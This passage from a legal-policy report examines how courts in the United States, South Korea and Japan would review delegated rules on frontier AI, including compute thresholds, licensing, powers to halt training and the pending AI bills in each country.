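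Licensing the release of models also raises a free-speech claim, however the delegation is worded. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably permit an approval system with adequate procedural safeguards. They think a law that makes AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. There is little precedent. In a 1996 case about encryption software, a trial court sided with an author who challenged a licensing requirement as a restraint on his speech, but the dispute never reached the Supreme Court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes building First Amendment protections into a licensing system anyway. The claim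 is probably strongest for developers that publish their weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate such models.

Clause (d) explicitly grants the power to stop training and limits it to cases of severe, imminent danger, so a challenge would mostly concern procedure and evidence. A developer could argue that three days is too long to wait for a hearing while an idle computing cluster is costing it money. It could also dispute the finding of imminent risk, but judges tend to defer to such predictions when officials connect them to national security. A 30-day order could also expire before a court ruled.

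| Rule | Main challenge under the one-sentence act | Chance the rule survives | Main challenge under the redraft | Chance the rule survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | "Frontier" refers to ability | 50–75% | Commerce chose the number badly | 95% |
| Reporting of tests | Some demands are excessive | 90% | Some demands are excessive | 95% |
| License before release | Major questions doctrine | 25% | Free speech | 80% |
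| Power to stop training | No such power in the act | 10% | Too little process for the developer | 75% |

The percentages concern the rules themselves. Commerce could have a valid power to stop training and still lose a case about one order.

### What a list of powers costs

The redraft lets Commerce change its numbers every year but not add new kinds of requirement. Suppose a developer trains a very capable model and uses it only inside the company, to do AI research. The license covers release outside the company, and the power to stop training ends when training does. Commerce could require tests, reports and security, but it could not forbid the internal use, however dangerous the tests showed the model to be. Under the one-sentence act, Commerce could at least argue that such a ban was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. Under the redraft, a judge would probably treat the omission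 as Congress's choice.

Adding a fifth item to clause (b), such as "take other measures necessary to prevent comparable risks," would give the agency less additional power than the wording suggests. Judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, much as Kagan read "regulate" in the tariff case by looking at the verbs around it. The phrase might cover a duty to keep records of tests, but probably not a ban on using a model internally, which is harsher than anything else in the clause.

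The list of factors also makes decisions easier to challenge, because a court can easily spot when an agency has overlooked a factor Congress told it to weigh. If Commerce refused a license after carefully studying the danger but said nothing about the model's benefits to medicine, the developer would probably win, and Commerce would have to decide again. Four factors are manageable, but some members of Congress would want to add jobs, competition, energy use and rivalry with China. Each addition would make every decision longer and easier to attack.

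Without the duty to update the threshold, developers could escape the rules as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then three years after Commerce set a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer could match the abilities of a 10^26 model with about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as much. In comments on a California report about frontier AI policy, LawAI noted that a threshold can also come to cover too many models, and warned that legislators will probably leave out updating mechanisms unless someone champions them.

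If the statute merely allowed Commerce to update the threshold, Commerce could do nothing. Courts could enforce a duty to update it every year, because the APA lets them compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. If Commerce skipped a year, a safety group could sue if it could show that the delay harmed it, though a judge would only order Commerce to make a decision, not to choose a particular number. The drawback is that Commerce would have to defend its threshold every year, and each change would give developers a new rule to challenge.

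### How much the real bills delegate

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, delegates very little. Congress itself would define an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The secretary of energy could propose a new definition by rule, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That requires votes in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, so changing the definition would be as hard as passing any other law. Nobody could argue that the agency had misread "frontier," but the threshold would probably stay at 10^26 long after it stopped making sense.

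The bill would create a federal testing program and forbid developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part and handed over the "materials and information necessary to carry out the program." These could include a model's code, training data and weights. Developers that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Unlike a licensing agency, the secretary would have no power to refuse deployment because of a bad test result, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that had failed every test.

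The most likely dispute would be over what "participate in the program" means. The bill has no deadline for the tests. If the secretary scheduled one for six months after a developer wanted to release a model, a judge would decide, without deferring to the secretary, whether the developer had to wait. I think the developer would have the better case, because the bill tells the secretary only to recommend licensing requirements to Congress, within 360 days. That implies that Congress had not yet created any.

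The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is far more restrictive, but Congress would make the largest decisions itself. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and on systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity." It also describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

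A major questions challenge to the pause or the ban would fail, because Congress would have ordered both explicitly. The main power Congress would delegate is deciding when and how development may resume. The summary's standard for that decision, "safe and secure development and deployment," is loose, but probably no looser than others the Supreme Court has accepted.

The bill also defines dangerous traits broadly. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The magazine, which opposes the bill, notes that the sponsors had said today's models can automate research, so the ban would seem to cover models already in use. A judge would decide what "greatly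 accelerate" means, and would be especially reluctant to rely on an agency's view because violators could go to prison.

A statute's default, meaning what developers may do when no valid rule is in force, matters as much as its wording. Under the one-sentence act, a developer that defeats the licensing rule in court can release its model the next day. A developer that got the new agency's rules struck down under the Sanders-Casar bill might only prolong the pause, because development can't resume until rules are in place. Developers would therefore have much less reason to sue, and the agency could write demanding rules with less fear that a court would overturn them.

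Anthropic's draft goes in the opposite direction. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37-page document never names the company. But Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating the draft, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who called the draft a translation of the company's policy ideas into legislative language and said it left out some things the company would like to see in law.

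The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, including later fine-tuning. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, setting the threshold at 10^25 instead of 10^26 would keep models with the abilities of today's 10^26-operation models covered for a little over three years. In the meantime, the law would cover more models that are far from the frontier.

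Commerce would be the regulator, and outside evaluators would grade each model every 180 days. But Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

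The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. That is stricter than current law, because it would also remove the deference agencies still receive on facts and policy. A company that had just lost its two best models to an unexplained letter would have an obvious reason to want this. But a judge with no technical staff would have to decide, probably in a hurry, whether a model could help someone kill 50 people. Hashim adds that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, and quotes a critic who notes that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving it available.

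| Bill | Who decides which models are covered | What the agency could decide | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Congress, at 10^26 operations | How to test, and what information it needs | Nobody on the basis of test results |
| Sanders-Casar | Congress, largely by ability | The rules and reviews that end the pause | Congress by default, then the new agency |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, at 10^25 operations | When to petition a court | A federal court |

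None of the three resembles the one-sentence act. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the redraft. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority" for a new under secretary of commerce, with 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules. These include minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for licensing the outside organizations that check them. The word "narrow" comes from the office's summary, but a judge would look at the bill's own terms. The bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency authority to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act*. That is the clearest difference from Anthropic's draft, which uses a similar measure of catastrophe but requires Commerce to convince a judge first.

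### Rules that take longer than models

Mark and Scher expect rulemaking procedures to be the biggest obstacle to an approval system, because agencies work on much longer schedules than AI developers. The history of the bubble rule supports them. EPA needed seven months to change one definition, and the courts needed another 32 months to decide that the change was lawful. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a compute threshold that was right when proposed would be more than nine times too high by the final ruling 39 months later. Four years after the herring fee rule came out, the courts still had not settled whether the fee was lawful.

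An agency can skip the comment period for good cause, such as when waiting would be dangerous, but courts read this exception narrowly. It might cover an urgent rule about a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, but it would be hard to use for a predictable yearly update.

I think Mark and Scher's worry applies more to general rules than to licensing. Once a licensing system exists, Commerce can respond to a new danger by putting a condition on the next license instead of writing a new rule. The deadline in the redraft's clause (c) would limit how long a developer waits. But that helps only after the first rules are in force, and developers would have little idea what Commerce wanted until it had decided a few applications.

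Lawsuits add delay only if a judge suspends the rule while the case is pending. A developer asking for a preliminary injunction has to show that it will probably win and that it will otherwise suffer harm that can't be repaired later. Such harm is easy to show for a licensing rule, since a company that misses six months of sales usually can't recover the money from the government. It is harder to show for a reporting rule, unless the report would reveal trade secrets. Judges are therefore most likely to block the licensing rule, which would do the most to keep a dangerous model off the market, at least under a statute as vague as the one-sentence act.

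It is now disputed whether such a ruling protects companies that did not sue. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people who did not sue. It left open whether the APA, which tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, lets them cancel a rule for everyone, a remedy called vacatur. In October 2026 the Trump administration asked the Court to settle the question, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*.

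The Biden administration had also argued against universal vacatur, so the disagreement isn't simply partisan. Justice Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 case that "set aside" may only mean that a judge should disregard the rule in the case at hand. Justice Kavanaugh defended the broader reading a year later, pointing out that some plaintiffs are harmed by a rule that governs somebody else. If Commerce adopted a weak safety rule and a group harmed by the rule sued, an order exempting only that group would be useless, because the rule never applied to the group.

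Ending vacatur would probably change less for frontier AI than for most industries. Very few companies train frontier models, and they could file a joint lawsuit within days. A rule on car emissions or overtime pay affects far more businesses, most of which would never sue. Even so, one AI developer could for a time be free to release a model without a license while its competitors had to wait.

Vacatur also affects how long a rule stays at risk. A plaintiff generally has six years to challenge a federal rule under the APA. Most courts used to count from the day the agency issued the rule, so a rule that survived for six years was fairly safe. The Supreme Court changed that in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), in which a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. The Court held 6–3 that the six years start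 when the rule first injures the plaintiff. Justice Jackson warned in dissent that new businesses could now challenge old rules indefinitely.

That matters a good deal in an industry where important companies are often only a few years old. If Commerce issued a compute threshold in 2028, a developer founded in 2033 could still challenge it in 2039. If the court could vacate the rule for everyone, that one developer could end a system the rest of the industry had followed for a decade. If the Supreme Court curbs vacatur, the developer might win relief only for itself, though its competitors would soon ask for the same treatment.

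Congress can close this gap in the statute. The Clean Air Act gives most challengers 60 days to sue after EPA publishes a rule, sends cases about national rules directly to the D.C. Circuit, and stops companies from raising the same objections later when EPA enforces the rule against them. Under a similar clause in the redraft, challengers would have to file nearly every lawsuit about the 2028 threshold in 2028, in one court. The developer founded in 2033 could still ask Commerce to change the threshold and sue if Commerce refused, but the existing threshold would stay in force during the case.

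## South Korea: the AI Basic Act, its enforcement decree and the courts

South Korea already has the kind of AI law that Congress is still debating. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act's enforcement decree, a presidential decree that fills in the statute's details, took effect the same day. The National Assembly wrote the main duties but let the president decide much of their scope by decree, which the president can change without a vote in the Assembly.

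When a law leaves details to the government, Korean courts usually accept the government's view of how strict a rule should be, but in some important cases they have ruled against it because the wrong branch of government made the decision.

### What the Act leaves to the decree

*A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) divides the law into three tracks: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact AI. The enforcement decree matters most for the second and third tracks.

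| Subject | Articles of the Act | What the Assembly decided | What it left to the decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the largest models | 32 | The duties, and training computation as the measure | The threshold |
| High-impact AI | 2 and 33–35 | Ten areas of use, and the duties | Further areas, and details of what counts |
| Fines | 43 | That the government may impose them | Details of how it does so |

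The decree sets the threshold for safety duties at 10^26 operations of training computation, the same figure as in the Biden administration's reporting rule. The European Union's threshold is a tenth of that. Asia Economy reported in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model met the Korean standard, but the government expected some to do so soon. Developers of systems above the threshold may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

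The Ministry of Science and ICT drafted a third layer of rules below the decree, a safety notice on how companies should assess risks, handle incidents and report to the government. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the draft combines the compute threshold with further, risk-based criteria for frontier systems.

The Assembly was more specific about high-impact AI, listing ten areas that include student assessment and some decisions by public institutions. It then added "other areas" with a significant impact on human life, physical safety and basic rights, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree" (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*). Companies that provide high-impact systems must plan how to protect users, arrange for human oversight and document what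 they have done. Under the decree, whether a system counts as high-impact depends on where people use it and how severe and frequent its effects on basic rights could be. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system could be subject to both the safety duties and the high-impact duties.

CCIA (2025), a trade group for American technology companies, objected to the draft decree's process for deciding which systems are high-impact, among other things. The ministry kept the draft largely unchanged. It promised to suspend fines temporarily but refused to suspend the duties, so companies still have to obey the Act (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). In July 2026, companies were still worried about the criteria for high-impact AI (이데일리, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*).

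Two later laws have amended the Act, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). The second, which the Assembly passed on December 30, 2025, mostly promotes the use of AI. Some parts took effect with the Act in January, and the rest followed on July 21 with a revised decree. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) shows how much the decree can decide. The Act directs officials to consult "AI-vulnerable" people, and the draft revision extended that group to jobseekers, farmers and employees of small companies outside the capital region, among others. Nobody is likely to sue over this extension, because it doesn't require the people it added to do anything.

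The AI Basic Act may change further. Members of the Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3, 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. In November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally amend existing laws, including the AI Basic Act, before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Defense is an exception because the Act doesn't cover it.

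### The constitutional limits on a decree

Article 75 of the Korean constitution allows two kinds of presidential decree. One fills in matters that a statute has delegated "with a specific scope," and the other covers what the government needs to carry out a statute. In *법외노조통보처분취소* (2020), a case about a teachers' union, the Supreme Court (대법원) concluded from this that a decree can't change people's rights and duties or add new ones unless a statute delegates the power.

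Article 107 divides the job of checking these limits. If a lawsuit depends on whether a statute is constitutional, the judge refers that question to the Constitutional Court. If it depends on whether a decree is lawful, the ordinary courts decide, and the Supreme Court has the last word. People can also complain directly to the Constitutional Court that a statute or decree violates their basic rights.

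The Constitutional Court uses Article 75 to strike down "blanket" delegations. It asks whether someone reading the statute could foresee the decree's general content. Judges read the statute as a whole, so a vague phrase may survive if other articles explain it. US courts applying the intelligible-principle test ask whether Congress gave an agency enough guidance, while the Korean court asks whether the public had enough warning. In practice, both tests often depend on the same evidence, such as definitions, purposes and lists of examples.

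The Constitutional Court (헌법재판소) relaxes the test where the subject is technical or changes quickly, because the Assembly can't keep rewriting the statute. It is stricter about criminal penalties and taxes. The court applied the relaxed test in a decision on internet newspapers, *신문 등의 진흥에 관한 법률 제2조 제2호 등 위헌확인 등* (2016). The statute required an internet newspaper to produce its own articles and publish continuously, and left further conditions to the decree. The court accepted this delegation partly because the government needed flexibility as technology changed.

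But the publishers won on the decree itself. The government had used its delegated power to set a minimum number of staff, and the court held that this requirement restricted press freedom too much. A court can therefore strike down a decree even when the delegation behind it is valid.

Under the second rule, the Assembly must settle essential matters itself rather than delegate them, especially when they restrict basic rights. The Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) explained that there is no fixed list of essential matters. The more important a subject is, and the more it needs public debate or compromise between competing interests, the more detail the Assembly has to put into the statute.

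This rule resembles the major questions doctrine, since both require more of the legislature on more important issues. But the Korean rule is potentially stricter. A US agency can satisfy the doctrine by pointing to clear authorization from Congress, whereas a clear authorization in South Korea can itself violate the Korean rule, because the Assembly delegated a decision that it should have made.

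### Who sets the television fee

The essential-matters rule owes much to a dispute about the monthly fee that South Korean households with a television pay to support the public broadcaster, the Korean Broadcasting System (KBS). The fee was 100 won in 1963 and rose to 2,500 won when color broadcasting began, according to *공영방송사 수신료 결정제도 개선 방안* (성, 2004).

In the 1990s, a statute required people to pay a licence fee to KBS, the public broadcaster, but let the KBS board set the amount with a minister's approval. In May 1999 the Constitutional Court held this unconstitutional. It reasoned that the fee took property from people whether or not they watched KBS, so the amount was an essential matter that the National Assembly could not leave to the broadcaster and a minister. The court kept the law in force for a limited time while the Assembly replaced it. Under the new system, the board proposes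 an amount and the Assembly must approve it.

Like the Korean case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* was about a charge that funds a public communications service. Justice Kagan thought Congress had controlled the phone charge well enough by describing what the money was for. The Korean judges cared instead about who chose the amount, which is closer to Justice Gorsuch's concern that voters should know whom to blame.

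There is only weak evidence that a requirement like this makes a fee harder to change. The fee was still 2,500 won in 2004, but it had also stayed at that level for the 18 years before the ruling. 성 writes that any proposed increase led to arguments about biased news and the reform of KBS. Those arguments would have made an increase difficult under either system.

The government and KBS did better in court after the Assembly took control of the fee amount. In its *Television Broadcast Receiving Fees Case* (2008), the Constitutional Court upheld both the duty to pay and a provision letting KBS have someone else collect the fee. In May 2024, it upheld a decree requiring collectors to separate the fee from electricity bills, despite KBS's objection, according to Asia Economy's *Constitutional Court Rules "KBS Subscription Fee and Electricity Bill Separate Collection*. The decree may have made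 the fee easier to avoid, but it didn't change what anyone owed.

### Nine dismissed teachers

The 2020 union case is the best evidence that Korean courts do not simply defer to agencies. The Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union had about 60,000 members. Its rules let dismissed teachers remain members, although the statute on teachers' unions limited membership to working teachers. In September 2013 the labor minister named nine dismissed teachers who were still active in the union and gave it a month to remove them. The union refused, and on October 24 the minister notified it that it was no longer a legal union.

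The next day, the education minister told regional offices to send full-time union officials back to their schools, reclaim the union's office space, stop collecting dues from teachers' pay and treat collective agreements as void.

Under the labor statute, an organization that admits people who are not workers does not count as a union, and officials must reject its registration. But the statute does not provide for taking away the status of a union that has already registered. That power appeared only in Article 9(2) of the enforcement decree.

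A lower court upheld the notice in 2016. In September 2020 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held the decree provision void. The majority reasoned that a union gains its legal status through registration and keeps it until an official takes it away, so the notice itself changed the union's rights. Because the notice was even more harmful than refusing registration, and because the constitution protects the right to organize, the government needed an explicit and specific delegation from the Assembly.

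The provision's history weakened the government's case. Until 1987, a statute let officials dissolve a union if a labor relations commission approved. The Assembly abolished that power because it threatened unions' independence. About five months later, the government introduced the notice by decree, without requiring the commission's approval. The majority concluded that the executive had used the decree to revive a power the legislature had deliberately abolished.

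Justice Kim Jae-hyung agreed that the union should win but rejected this reasoning. He thought that under the statute an organization with dismissed members already "does not count" as a union, so the minister could not have acted unlawfully by notifying the union of this. In his view the problem was the statute, which could disqualify a union of 60,000 people because of nine members.

His reading of the words is at least as natural as the majority's, so judges who wanted to defer could easily have done so. That makes the decision more revealing. The majority gave the minister's reading no special weight and demanded something close to Gorsuch's clear-statement rule. Two justices dissented.

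In 2015, the Constitutional Court had rejected the union's challenge to the Assembly's rule excluding dismissed teachers from membership. The union later won its challenge to what the government had added, but almost seven years after the notice.

### The climate targets

The third decision concerned a framework statute with a numerical target, so it is the closest of the three to the AI Basic Act. Article 8(1) of South Korea's climate law required the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 35 percent from their 2018 level by 2030 and left the exact percentage to a decree. The government chose 40 percent. Young people and others filed four complaints between 2020 and 2023, including one on behalf of a fetus, arguing that the targets were too weak to protect them.

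The Constitutional Court of Korea deferred to the government in the part of its August 2024 ruling that rejected the complaint about the 40 percent emissions target. It said it had only limited power to review how the state protects people, because the legislature and the executive answer to voters. It asked whether the state had taken at least the minimum appropriate and effective measures. Countries had no agreed formula for dividing emission cuts, and the government had pointed to South Korea's large manufacturing sector and need for reliable energy.

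The complainants also challenged the delegation to the decree as a blanket one. The court didn't rule on that claim separately, because the Assembly had delegated only the choice of a percentage and had set a minimum.

The plaintiffs won on the years after 2030. The statute aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050 but set no numerical targets for 2031 to 2049, requiring only that the government set new ones every five years. According to International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)*, the court found that this gap could shift too much of the burden to the future. It also held that the Assembly had to settle such long-term decisions in the statute. A government facing an election has an obvious reason to postpone burdens, so it makes sense to require the Assembly to vote publicly on when people will bear them.

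The court gave the Assembly until February 28, 2026 to fix the law, but the amendment did not become law until September 8. It requires emissions cuts of 53 to 61 percent from the 2018 level by 2035, 69 to 80 percent by 2040 and 84 to 90 percent by 2045. Although the ruling was about essential matters, the Assembly set ranges, which still leave the government considerable discretion.

These three rulings contradict the claim that Korean judges leave the boundaries of a delegation to the government, but they are prominent cases and don't show how often the government loses. This section has no Korean figure to compare with the 57 percent win rate that Goodwin and Holm found for US agencies after Loper Bright. The cases on internet newspapers and fee collection suggest that judges readily accept delegations over technical conditions and administrative methods.

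### Would the AI threshold survive?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and refuses to carry out the safety duties. The ministry orders it to comply, and the developer sues. It would first argue that Article 32 is a blanket delegation, because the Act gives no minimum or maximum for the threshold. Nobody reading the Act could have known whether the government would choose 10^26 operations or 10^23, which would cover far more companies. The climate law at least set a floor of 35 percent.

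The government would have the better case. The Assembly chose training computation as the measure and spelled out what developers above the threshold must do. Even without knowing the number, a reader can tell that the Act aims at unusually large models. The subject is also about as technical and fast-changing as any the court has considered, so the relaxed test should apply. Judges might look more closely because developers can be fined, but the fines are administrative rather than criminal.

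The developer could argue instead that the threshold is an essential matter because it determines who has to obey. That argument is also fairly weak at 10^26 operations, because writing a risk plan and reporting to a ministry restrict a company much less than losing its legal status restricts a union. If the government lowered the threshold far enough to cover small companies and university laboratories, judges would have more reason to say that the Assembly should have set some limit.

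The ministry's further criteria could cause more legal trouble than the computation threshold. A developer would have little reason to object if the criteria exempted some models above the threshold. But if they covered a model below it because officials considered it dangerous, the developer could argue that the Assembly had chosen computation as the measure and the ministry had replaced it. The union case would make that a strong argument.

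The open-ended category of high-impact AI is riskier still. The ten listed areas help a reader guess what else the government might add, much as the specific items in a US statutory list limit the general phrase at the end. A decree covering software that assigns work to employees would probably survive a legal challenge, since such decisions can seriously affect people's rights, but one covering film recommendations probably would not. A member of the Assembly has proposed adding AI for work assignments and personnel management to the Act itself, which would be safer than adding it by decree.

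A license would almost certainly need a new statute. Amending the decree to make companies get permission before training or releasing a model would impose a heavy restriction that the safety duties don't mention. That is close to what the labor ministry did to the teachers. The bill on designating high-risk models suggests that some legislators also think stronger controls need a statutory basis.

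### How a challenge would reach the courts

A company that receives an order or a fine can sue in the ordinary courts and ask the judge not to apply the decree. If it objects to the Act itself, it can ask the judge to refer the question to the Constitutional Court. This route suits most developers because they can wait until the ministry acts. But while the ministry is holding back on fines, a company may have little reason to sue.

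A direct complaint to the Constitutional Court is faster to start but has short deadlines. A person must normally file within 90 days of learning about a violation and within a year of its occurrence. For a company affected from the day the Act took effect, the 90 days probably ended in April 2026. A company that crosses the threshold later could argue that the deadlines run from that date, as the truck stop did in *Corner Post*.

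Since March 2026, parties who lose in court have been able to ask the Constitutional Court to review the judgment. By June 23, it had sent only nine of 1,075 such petitions to its full bench, according to Asia Economy's *Constitutional Court to Hear Journalists' Petition Over Defamation Liability for Reporting Facts*.

The benefit to a developer of winning in court depends on whether it defeats the decree or the Act. If a court finds a decree provision void, an order based on that provision is invalid too, as the union's notice was. If the Constitutional Court finds a defect in the Act, it may leave the provision in force until the Assembly amends it, as it did with the television fee and the climate target, so a developer could win its case and still have to comply for another year or two.

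People who think the AI rules are too weak could also try to use the climate ruling. They could argue that a threshold of 10^26 operations leaves dangerous models uncovered and fails to protect their lives and safety. They would probably lose, because the court requires only minimum protection and governments have not agreed on a threshold. A complaint that the government had let the number go out of date for years would be closer to the part of the climate case that succeeded. The complainants would still need evidence of the danger. In the climate case, the court could rely on decades of international scientific reports, which have no equivalent for AI.

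## Japan: the AI Promotion Act and the review of cabinet orders and ordinances

Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes no penalties and delegates hardly any power to make binding rules. Japanese judges therefore have almost no AI rules to review, unlike South Korean judges, who can test such rules against a detailed statute and a decree. This may soon change, because in November 2026 the government outlined amendments that would put enforceable duties on providers of advanced AI. The details would probably come in cabinet orders, which the whole cabinet makes under a statute, or in ministerial ordinances, which a single minister makes. Japan's Supreme Court rarely objects to how much power the Diet, the country's parliament, delegates, but it has struck down several rules because a minister went further than the statute allowed.

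### A law that mostly binds the government

The Diet passed the act on May 28, 2025, making Japan the second major Asia-Pacific economy with comprehensive AI legislation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The government's summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, describes the aim as making Japan the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI."

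Most of the 28 articles in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) set out government tasks, such as funding research, sharing computing facilities and training specialists. In Article 7, the one firm-sounding duty on companies that develop or use AI is that they "must cooperate" with the government's measures. The act doesn't define cooperation, and a company that refuses faces no penalty.

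Three other articles describe how the government is supposed to deal with risks. Under Article 13, it writes guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16, it collects information, studies cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan. A headquarters made up of the prime minister and the other ministers drafts the plan, and the cabinet adopts it. The plan sets policy for ministries and doesn't bind companies. The government adopted the first plan in December 2025 and within about six months published a draft revision responding to the risk of cyberattacks that use advanced models, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

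The act delegates to cabinet orders only the date on which some chapters took effect and the remaining details of the headquarters. Japan therefore has no equivalent of the Korean decree's compute threshold.

Suppose the government used Article 16 to advise a developer to delay a model, and the developer released it anyway. The developer would have broken no enforceable rule, so the government would have no case to bring. If the developer followed the advice, it would have acted voluntarily, and a judge would have no order to annul. A code that urges AI companies to disclose their training data has the same problem. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reports public skepticism about the code because it isn't binding.

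Guidance can still matter a lot in practice. In *An Overview of Japanese Administrative Law*, Okitsu (2025) repeats a common remark that frontline officials give internal notices and manuals more weight than the law. But he explains that these documents are not law, so in principle they can't determine whether an official acted legally.

### The amendments of November 2026

A working group of seven academics, lawyers and business representatives began reviewing the law on October 28, 2026. Some members thought Article 16 was only partly effective, the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). One objection was that the article covers cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, but the government might need information while harm is still only a risk. The group later disclosed in its outline that some companies had refused to cooperate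 with an investigation under the article.

That outline, dated November 18, would keep the existing approach for most AI and add binding rules for a small part of it. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) sets out its contents:

| Subject | Act in force | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Companies cooperate with government policy | Providers of advanced AI must take safety measures |
| Information | The government may ask for it | Providers must report serious harm and answer official requests |
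| Enforcement | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or disobeying orders |

The new duties would apply only to AI that could play a central role in causing serious harm, through cyberattacks, terrorism or the system's own unexpected behavior. They would also cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. The outline doesn't set a numerical threshold. The group had looked at the thresholds of 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and other American states. But one member pointed out that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would fall, so the law should also use a measure of ability.

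The outline calls its penalties "indirect" because a company would be punished only after ignoring the government, not merely for developing an unsafe model. One passage would penalize companies that don't follow a recommendation, but the summary of the proposed law mentions only reports and orders. The final wording matters because a recommendation would effectively be an order if companies could be punished for ignoring it.

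Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary measures were insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers. Google asked the group to avoid any pre-release requirements for models. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that a government panel outlined a draft bill on November 27, and that the government hopes to finalize it early and submit it to the Diet. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. The outline of nine days earlier gave no figures, so these could easily change.

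### How much the Diet may delegate

Article 41 of the Japanese constitution makes the Diet the "sole law-making organ of the State." Article 73(6) lets the cabinet issue orders to carry out the constitution and statutes, but a cabinet order may include criminal penalties only if a statute authorizes them. Neither article specifies how much guidance the Diet has to give when it delegates power.

Japanese scholars filled the gap largely with ideas from German law. Okitsu writes that the constitution does not explicitly state the principle that administration must rest on statute, and that scholars still disagree on its exact content. They generally accept that the Diet may not delegate a subject wholesale, which is essentially the same rule as Korea's ban on blanket delegation. They also accept that a cabinet order or ordinance may not go beyond the purpose and scope of the statute that authorizes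 it.

The leading case on blanket delegation began in 1967 in Sarufutsu, a village in Hokkaido. A post office worker put up six election posters for a socialist candidate and gave out about 184 more. The National Public Service Act banned officials from taking part in "political acts" but left a personnel agency to define the term in its rules. Breaking those rules was punishable by up to three years in prison. The lower courts acquitted the man because he was a junior employee who had acted outside working hours.

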